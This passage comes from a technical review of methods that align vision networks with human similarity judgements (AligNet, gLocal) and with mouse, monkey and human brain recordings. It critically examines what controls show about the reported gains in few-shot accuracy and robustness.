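They began with SigLIP-So400m, a large image and text model, and fitted a linear map from its features to the THINGS choices, again with a penalty that kept the map close to a change of scale. The target was the estimated share of people who would choose each of the three options, rather than each person's single choice. If 80% would call the fern the odd one out, the map should give it a probability of 80%. Agreement with individual choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, near the ceiling of 67%. This adjusted SigLIP is the surrogate teacher, whose outputs are used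 in place of human judgements.

Next they ran the surrogate on ImageNet and used its features to sort the images into 500 clusters. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, they recorded the surrogate's three probabilities rather than collecting human judgements.

Finally, they trained other vision models on these labels:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{surrogate}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{student}}\big)+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2 ,$$

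averaged over triplets. The first term compares the two networks' probabilities for the three pairs, so it is a relational loss. The second keeps the student's weights $\theta$ close to their pretrained values $\theta_0$, for much the same reason as the penalty in gLocal. The students were vision transformers with very different pretraining, from ImageNet labels to image captions.

This is ordinary distillation with a human-adjusted teacher, which makes it easier to ask where a student's gains come from. They could come from the human judgements, the other information in SigLIP's representations, or the extra training on 10 million triplets. The most useful control is UnaligNet, which follows the same procedure but skips the fit to THINGS.

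### Agreement with people

To test the students on new judgements, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected a data set called Levels from 473 people, with five judging each triplet. Each triplet contains three quite different things, three images of one category, or two images of one category and one of another. The table shows how often each model matched the majority choice on triplets of three different things, where AligNet helped most. "Linear map" means fitting the student's own frozen features to THINGS, without a surrogate.

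| Student | Before | Unaligned surrogate | Linear map | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| CapPa, trained on captions | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 57.4% | 49.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP, trained on images and text | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 68.5% |

How much of the improvement comes from the human judgements depends on the student. For ViT-B, which started near chance, distillation from an unaligned SigLIP produced 20 of the 32 points of improvement. Fitting the human judgements with only ViT-B's own features helped little, which is consistent with the gLocal finding that a linear map could bring out little in ImageNet classifiers. For SigLIP and CapPa, a linear map fitted to human choices produced nearly all of the improvement, and the full pipeline added little. Distillation from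 the unaligned surrogate made DINOv2 less human-like, so its improvement clearly came from the human judgements.

All the AligNet students scored above the human figure of 61.9%, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the human figure measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the others. If 60% of people would choose the fern and 40% the dog, a model that always chooses the fern will usually match the majority, while a single person will match it much less often.

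On triplets from a single category, ViT-B rose from 46.0% to 60.0%, but the unaligned surrogate alone raised it to 57.0%. That makes sense, because THINGS contains no comparisons within a category.

The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. People take longer over hard triplets. Before training, the models' uncertainty on the broad triplets barely correlated with people's response times (−0.01 to 0.18). After AligNet, the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51. The unaligned version gave weaker correlations for every model, and for DINOv2 it lowered them. The students weren't trained on response times, so this is some of the better evidence that they learned more about people than which image they choose.

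In another test, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained ViT-B with and without the human step, selected 200 image pairs whose similarity the two versions disagreed about most, and asked 49 people to rate the pairs. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the aligned version and −0.12 with the unaligned one. The two versions differ only in the human step, so the comparison isolates its effect well. The size of the effect is harder to generalize, because these pairs were the most extreme disagreements out of a great many, and the researchers told people to rate content and ignore superficial visual features, which is close to asking for what AligNet is designed to capture.

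The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, on Levels. It matched the majority on 61.3% of the broad triplets, more than any of the vision models before alignment but less than all of them afterwards. The researchers suggest that language models might also benefit from alignment, because next-word prediction mostly trains a model to separate likely words from close competitors and does little to organize the rest. The Gemini result doesn't show whether this would work, because the researchers tested Gemini without training it further.

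### Few-shot learning and shifted data

With one labelled example per class, AligNet raised accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. DINOv2's accuracy on cat and dog breeds rose to 2.7 times its original level. Larger classifiers gained more. With ten examples per class, accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 points for the smallest of three ImageNet classifiers and 8.3 points for the largest.

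Students of the unaligned surrogate improved nearly as much on the one-example tests, so most of this gain didn't come from the human judgements. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues attribute the improvement "in large part" to the teacher model and the distillation method. Aligning the surrogate with human judgements added a small but statistically significant further gain.

Fine-tuning a student directly on THINGS, without a surrogate, almost always lowered its one-example ImageNet accuracy. It also produced less agreement with people than AligNet did, even on THINGS itself, apparently because the student overfitted to 1,854 photographs. Random triplets did substantially worse than triplets drawn from clusters, while triplets drawn using ImageNet's class labels did as well as those from clusters. Some of the benefit may therefore come from showing the student which images belong together,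 which ordinary labels can do.

The main test on shifted data was BREEDS, a set of four benchmarks that includes Entity-13 and Entity-30. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then be tested on poodles. Every student improved on all four benchmarks. A vision transformer with random starting weights, trained only on AligNet's triplets, did as well as the pretrained students on two of them.

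This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, BREEDS takes its images from ImageNet, and AligNet trains on the whole ImageNet training set. The classifier hasn't seen poodles, but the features were trained on them, and the student may already have learned from the surrogate to place poodles near Dalmatians. Second, BREEDS defines its categories with a human-made hierarchy of concepts, so it favours models with the structure that AligNet adds. The benefit is real for anyone who needs those categories, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar data of other kinds.

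ImageNet-A is a tougher test because it contains natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people usually don't. AligNet raised accuracy on it by 5.6 points on average and by 9.5 at most. The average gains were only 1.8 points on corrupted images and 1.4 on ImageNet-R, and the SigLIP students got slightly worse. The newer SigLIP2 gained almost nothing on these tests and sometimes lost accuracy.

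The unaligned comparison covers the one-example tests but not BREEDS or ImageNet-A. As suggestive evidence that the human judgements helped, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues point out that SigLIP-So400m itself improved on BREEDS when they trained it on AligNet, and that some students outperformed it on Entity-30. A model can't learn much from a copy of itself, so the human adjustment is a reasonable explanation. The cluster-based triplets are another, because they were also new to SigLIP. Running UnaligNet on the same benchmarks would distinguish between the two explanations.

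### Judgements about appearance

People can also judge how alike two images look, regardless of what they show. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several vision models on such judgements about triplets of synthetic images. The models got better at counting objects, dividing an image into its parts, estimating depth, retrieving particular objects and choosing examples for another model to consult (retrieval-augmented generation). Performance on other tasks, including those with medical images and frames from 3D environments, mostly stayed the same.

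These tasks have little in common with Entity-13. Counting and depth tasks depend on layout, which barely matters in a THINGS choice between a dog, a lizard and a fern. "Human similarity" therefore covers several different targets, and a network can benefit from one without getting the benefits of another.

The result needs the same kind of control as AligNet to show that the human judgements matter, because fine-tuning on any sensibly labelled triplets of synthetic images might improve counting and depth estimation. Repeating the fine-tuning on the same triplets, labelled by a good network instead of people, would show how much the human judgements contributed.

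### Are human-like models better in general?

The studies above changed a model and measured the effect. An easier approach is to compare many existing models and test whether the more human-like ones perform better. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) did this with 491 vision models and found a U-shaped relation, as an information-theoretic analysis had predicted. Models that were very similar or very dissimilar to people learned better from a few examples than models in between. The highly aligned models were also more robust to shifted data and to natural images that tend to fool networks.

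They conclude that alignment with people is often sufficient for these abilities but not necessary. The left side of the U supports the claim that it isn't necessary, since a model there can do well with a structure unlike ours. Adding a human-alignment loss to such a model might make it worse before making it better.

The first half is harder to extend from comparing models to training them. gLocal's naive map raised CLIP's agreement with people close to the ceiling but lowered its accuracy by 20 points. Among unadjusted models, better training data may explain both the alignment and the performance, and forcing a model's alignment up doesn't improve the data it was trained on.

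Even the correlation depends on which human judgements are used. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) compared vision transformers with people's ratings of distorted images. Larger models matched these ratings less well, and so did models that had seen each image more often. Stronger augmentation and regularization, which are standard ways to improve generalization, also lowered the match.

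Human-like similarities may also make a model easier for people to interpret. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) showed people what one of a model's features had responded to before, then tested whether they could predict where it would respond in a new image. Features from self-supervised and foundation models were harder to predict than those from supervised models. According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), models that share people's broad categories tend to be much easier to interpret, while matching finer visual judgements matters less. This again compares existing models, so whether AligNet would make a given model easier to understand is an open question, but it would be easy to test.

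### Did the errors become more human?

The evidence that AligNet's students are human-like comes from similarity tasks, which are close to what the students trained on. For classification, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues report accuracy but don't compare the students' mistakes with people's.

The ImageNet-A result can't replace that comparison. People get most of those photographs right, so higher accuracy automatically raises agreement with people. The informative images are those that the network still gets wrong and those that people get wrong.

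There is some reason to expect alignment to change a classifier's mistakes. Before alignment, ViT-B placed lizards near certain plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards it placed them near other animals. A classifier built on the new features might then mistake a lizard for a frog instead of a fern, which is closer to the mistake a person would make. But people confuse lizards with frogs on particular photographs, perhaps dark or blurred ones, and a network could make all its mistakes within the right broad category while making them on entirely different images.

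To find out, researchers could show people and networks the same difficult photographs, then measure how often both give the same wrong answer. The right comparison would be between AligNet and UnaligNet students of equal accuracy.

There is less reason to expect alignment to have much effect on errors caused by blur or noise. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues also tested the early layers of five models on human judgements of small, distorted image patches. Alignment changed the scores by less than two percentage points on every type of distortion, and DINOv1 got slightly worse on one of the two groups of tests. The training had reorganized the later layers far more than the early ones, which are the first to process blurred edges.

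## What happens when the target is brain recordings?

Brain recordings provide activations, which similarity judgements do not. An experimenter shows images to an animal or a person and records how each neuron responds. With fMRI, the recorded responses are from voxels, small blocks of brain tissue whose blood flow the scanner tracks. Either method gives a table like the one for a network layer, so researchers can compute a Gram matrix from it or train a regressor to predict it from the student's activations.

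The table is much noisier than a network's, though, because a neuron responds differently each time the same image appears. Write the measured response to image $i$ as $s_i+n_i$, where $s_i$ is the repeatable part and $n_i$ is noise that is unrelated from one trial to the next. With many neurons, the measured similarity of two images is then roughly

$$\cos(s_i+n_i,\;s_j+n_j)\;\approx\;\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2+\lVert n\rVert^2}\,\cos(s_i,s_j),$$

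assuming that signal and noise have about the same size for both images. If the two are equally strong, a true similarity of 0.6 comes out as 0.3. Averaging ten repeats of each image brings it back to about 0.55, but then the experimenter has time for only a tenth as many images.

Most researchers get around this by training a network to predict the recordings and using its predictions as the target. The network gives the same prediction every time it sees an image, and it can make predictions for images that the animal never saw. As with AligNet, the student then learns from another network, which here stands in for the brain. The accuracy of that network's predictions depends on the images. Harvard SEAS's *Evaluating how brains generalize* describes work by Spandan Madan and colleagues on monkey data, in which network models of the brain did well on familiar kinds of images but broke down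 under new conditions.

### Mouse visual cortex

In the best-known early experiment, *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) showed mice 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs for half a second each and recorded from V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. Each scan covered about 8,000 neurons. The mice saw 100 of the photographs ten times and the other 5,000 once.

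Similarities computed from single trials correlated at only 0.39 with the averages over repeated trials. Similarities from a predictive model, which also accounted for the mouse's pupils and running speed, correlated at 0.73. Li and colleagues averaged the model's similarities over eight scans and used the 5,000 photographs shown once, which form about 12.5 million pairs.

The student was a ResNet18 that learned to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images. At each step it also processed pairs of the mouse photographs, with the loss

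$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\alpha\big[\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{student}}_{ij})-\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{mouse}}_{ij})\big]^2 ,$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the centred responses to images $i$ and $j$. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1. Mistaking a similarity of 0.9 for 0.8 costs about 14 times as much as mistaking 0.1 for 0, so the loss depends heavily on getting the most similar pairs right. The student's similarity was a weighted average over five layers, and training also set the weights. In most runs nearly all the weight ended up on one fairly early layer.

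At the highest level of random noise, the regularized network classified about 50% of the test images correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. It lost only a little accuracy on clean images. Similarities taken directly from the noisy recordings did not give the same improvement.

Li and colleagues also measured the smallest adversarial change that altered each network's answer. The table gives the median over 1,000 images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The VGG target came from a pretrained image classifier, specifically from a layer that earlier work had found especially similar to V1.

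| Target for the similarity loss | Largest change to any pixel | Overall size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Shuffled similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| VGG features | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse target did best, but shuffled similarities still produced about half of the gain on both measures, even though they contain no information about which photographs the mouse brain treats as alike. The gain is also small. A change of 0.0034 is less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, and the comparable figure for an adversarially trained network was 0.029. All the networks were about equally weak against attacks limited only in how many pixels they could alter.

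Li and colleagues called it the most important open question which aspects of the neural representation were responsible for the improvement.

### A target made from pixels

A later experiment suggests that much of the answer is in the images themselves. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, compared the mouse similarities with a much simpler measure, the cosine similarity between the pixels of each pair of images. The two correlated at 0.83, so the mouse similarities largely reflected which photographs had light and dark areas in the same places.

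They then repeated the experiment with the pixel table as the target. This made the network somewhat more robust to random noise and to one adversarial attack, but not to adversarial images made for another network. A cruder target worked better. If $P_{ij}$ is the pixel similarity of two images and $\theta$ is a threshold, usually 0.8, the new target is

$$S_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P_{ij}>\theta,\\ -1 & \text{if } P_{ij}<-\theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

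Image pairs with pixel similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2 get targets of 1, 0 and 0. The student learns to give nearly identical images the same representation and to keep the representations of almost all other pairs at right angles. This plausibly helps with noise, since a photograph and a slightly noisy copy of it are nearly identical.

The thresholded target matched the mouse target on all three tests, and both failed on an attack called SimBA. Even 100 images were enough for a meaningful gain.

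This weakens the claim that the student inherited its robustness from the mouse. If a target computed without any animal data gives the same benefit, the benefit can't be evidence that the student acquired something only a brain could supply. Attias and colleagues prefer the more favourable interpretation that V1 may really treat nearly identical images as equivalent, and that the recordings led researchers to a useful rule. Even then, a student can be trained on the rule without the recordings.

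The mouse-trained and pixel-trained networks have been shown to be equally robust only against some kinds of attack. Attias and colleagues used attacks that don't need access to the network's weights, while Li and colleagues also used stronger ones that follow its gradients. The threshold and the weight of the loss were chosen partly by checking which values made the network robust, which wouldn't be possible for an unknown kind of distortion. Equal robustness also doesn't show that the two networks compute the same thing.

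### What a shuffled target can still teach

In *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) used recordings of 392 V1 neurons in three anaesthetized macaques shown 270 natural images. They trained small networks to classify CIFAR-100, and added a second loss that trained an early layer to match the similarities between the neurons' responses to different images. They applied this second loss for only the first 10 of 100 passes through the data.

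Federer and colleagues found that the monkey data improved accuracy in every kind of network they tried, but only modestly. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, a 2022 paper on a related regularizer, calls the improvement slight. The monkey data also made the networks less sensitive to mislabelled training images. When Federer and colleagues shuffled each neuron's responses among the images, accuracy was almost as high as with the real data.

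They also looked at the kind of mistakes the networks made. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into broader categories, so confusing a mouse with a squirrel is a milder error than confusing it with a skyscraper. The share of errors that stayed within the right category was 22.8% without a teacher and 23.9% with either the monkey data or the shuffled data. The increase therefore isn't evidence that the monkey data helped the network make more sensible mistakes.

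Why would meaningless targets help at all? Another control in the same experiment offers a clue. Federer and colleagues drew random vectors with the same mean (0.495) and standard deviation (0.582) as the monkey responses, and a second set with a mean of 5. The first set worked better than the second. They did not centre the responses before computing similarities, so if every entry has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, two unrelated vectors have an expected similarity of about

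$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

This is 0.42 for the first set and 0.99 for the second. The first target trains the layer to keep all its images moderately far apart, and the second trains it to respond almost identically to every image. A random target can therefore usefully guide how widely the representations are spread, even though it contains no information about any particular image. Federer and colleagues concluded something similar after finding that activations varied more in the networks trained on monkey data.

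Accuracy fell when Federer and colleagues trained deeper layers using recordings from two later areas, V4 and inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They caution that they may not have found the right settings, and that the data came from a different laboratory.

In other experiments, shuffled data gave no benefit. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques over about 24,000 images. They trained a VGG-19 to classify small greyscale photographs and, from one of its middle layers, to predict the neurons' responses. The targets again came from a predictive model. The network never trained on distorted images, but it was more accurate than an ordinary one on 9 of 14 kinds of distortion, mostly noise, blur and digital artefacts. It gained nothing on weather effects such as snow and fog.

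This result looks like better evidence for the brain than the earlier ones, but the shuffled control was also easier to beat. Safarani and colleagues in effect used the hint loss with a monkey as the teacher, training a regressor to predict the monkey's neural responses from the student's activations. If the responses belong to a different, randomly chosen image, the regressor can do no better than predict each neuron's average response. It can do that with its bias terms alone, so the loss has little lasting effect on the student's features. With a shuffled similarity table, by contrast, the layer itself has to change to fit the target. The control therefore shows that real data beat a loss that barely affects the features, but not that they beat other informative targets.

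For comparison, Safarani and colleagues trained a network whose early layers were robust to all 14 distortions, then recorded its responses to undistorted photographs through a readout fitted to monkey data. A student trained on those responses became almost as robust as that network. So a student can acquire robustness from responses to clean images, at least when it has the same architecture as its teacher. The monkey-trained student's middle layer put more emphasis on the edges of the main object than this student's did, so it was not simply a weaker version of this student.

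### Later visual areas

V1 responds mainly to simple features such as oriented edges, so a pixel-based substitute is most plausible there. IT cortex, near the end of the chain of visual areas, is a more natural teacher for object recognition. Dapello and colleagues tested IT as a teacher in 2023 with recordings from six macaques. They fine-tuned CORnet-S, a network whose stages correspond to visual areas, on object classification together with a CKA loss that pulled its last stage towards the recordings. They then checked the match on animals left out of training.

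Their experiment compared the network's errors with people's, image by image. Across many training conditions, the networks that resembled IT more closely also made more human-like errors and were harder to fool with adversarial images. Both improvements carried over to images in a different style, but neither carried over to object categories that were missing from the recordings.

That last result matters for the inheritance claim because a student that had acquired the monkey's general way of seeing should also have shown the benefit on objects outside the probe set. The student seems to have learned something closer to a better arrangement of the particular objects in the recordings. The relation between IT similarity and human-like errors is also a correlation across networks, and something else that varied between training conditions could have contributed to both.

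In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) used high-resolution fMRI from one person who had viewed 9,841 photographs. They trained a separate predictor of brain responses for each of seven visual areas, from V1 to the temporal-occipital region (TO). Each predictor then served as the teacher for a ResNet18 learning to classify 50 ImageNet categories. The student had one output for the category and another for the predicted brain responses.

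All seven guided networks resisted adversarial attacks better than the controls, and those guided by later brain areas tended to be more robust. Guidance from V2 was no better than guidance from V1, and guidance from TO was best. The ordering held across several attacks, when the researchers reused the networks' features to write captions, and on CIFAR-100, though the gains there were smaller. Predictors made from three other people's scans gave a similar ordering.

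The controls included mismatched images, which have the weakness described above, and an untrained predictor with random weights. The untrained predictor is a more demanding control because its output depends consistently on the image, so a student can learn to predict it, but doing so didn't help. The ranking of the brain areas is also a useful control, since all seven predictors had the same architecture and trained on the same photographs. TO's advantage is hard to interpret, though, because the area is known mainly for its response to motion, and it also had the cleanest signal and the most accurate predictor. Some of the advantage may be due to better data, as Shao, Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

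The guided networks also relied more on shape and less on texture, especially those guided by later areas. Networks smoothed by stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, did not become as shape-biased. The shift toward shape makes the guided networks more like people in one respect, but not necessarily in which photographs they get wrong.

### Is it just a preference for coarse detail?

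Adversarial changes often consist of fine, high-frequency patterns, so a network that relied on coarse detail would be harder to fool. Attias and colleagues found that their pixel-trained networks relied more on low frequencies, and earlier work had found the same for networks trained on mouse data. If this were the whole explanation, blurring some of the training images might improve robustness as much as training on brain data.

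Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this on the fMRI-guided networks in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They analysed the image changes that fooled each network to find which spatial frequencies it depended on. Reliance on a middle band that people need for recognizing objects (28 to 56 cycles across the image) had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness, compared with 0.87 for reliance on the lowest frequencies.

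Next they trained new networks to rely on these bands directly, by scrambling the rest of the image in 30% or 50% of the training photographs. Relying more on the middle band made networks less robust, and the effect grew with the reliance. Relying more on low frequencies improved robustness slightly at best, although this training shifted the networks' reliance much further than brain guidance had. Combining the two bands also reduced robustness. Hardly any of these networks came closer to the brain's table of similarities.

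So a near-perfect correlation across networks disappeared, and in one case reversed, when the researchers manipulated the supposed cause. The correlation between IT similarity and human-like errors needs the same kind of test.

Although a target made from pixels can replace mouse V1, low frequencies alone can't replace human TO. The student still may not need the detail in the scans. Shao, Ren and colleagues note that in the earlier work on guided networks, imposing only coarse geometric properties of the human representation qualitatively reproduced the robustness benefit. Ordinary category labels or a good pretrained network might also provide those properties. Training the same ResNet18 on Attias and colleagues' thresholded target, and on the features of an ordinary network given the same photographs, would show how much of the gain is particular to the brain.

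### Neurons, behaviour and robustness

A student trained on brain recordings may predict neural activity better, behave more like a person, or become more robust. Evidence for one of these results is often poor evidence for the others, even though an ideal model of human vision would achieve all three.

Better prediction of neurons is the least surprising result, because it is close to what the loss optimizes. Safarani and colleagues found that students that predicted V1 better were also more robust, even after allowing for their accuracy on clean images. Accurate prediction on natural images can still leave much about a network undetermined. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks that predict visual neurons accurately vary dramatically in how well they can generate images that drive those neurons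 as intended. Such images lie outside the probe set.

People are hardly affected by small adversarial changes to images, so a network that resists them has become more like a person on those images, but not necessarily in other ways. Adversarial training produces far more of this resistance than mouse recordings do, and it uses no brain data. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) rejects, in its title, the inference from robustness to human-like behaviour. Of the experiments above, only the one by Dapello and colleagues compared its network's errors with people's image by image.

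The brain may not be an especially robust teacher at the level of single neurons. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) used a network model of the visual system to find small image changes that would disturb individual sites in monkey IT cortex, then measured the sites' responses. The sites were about as sensitive as units in an adversarially trained network. If monkeys still recognize the altered objects, their robustness may come from how later areas combine the signals of many neurons, which IT recordings don't include.
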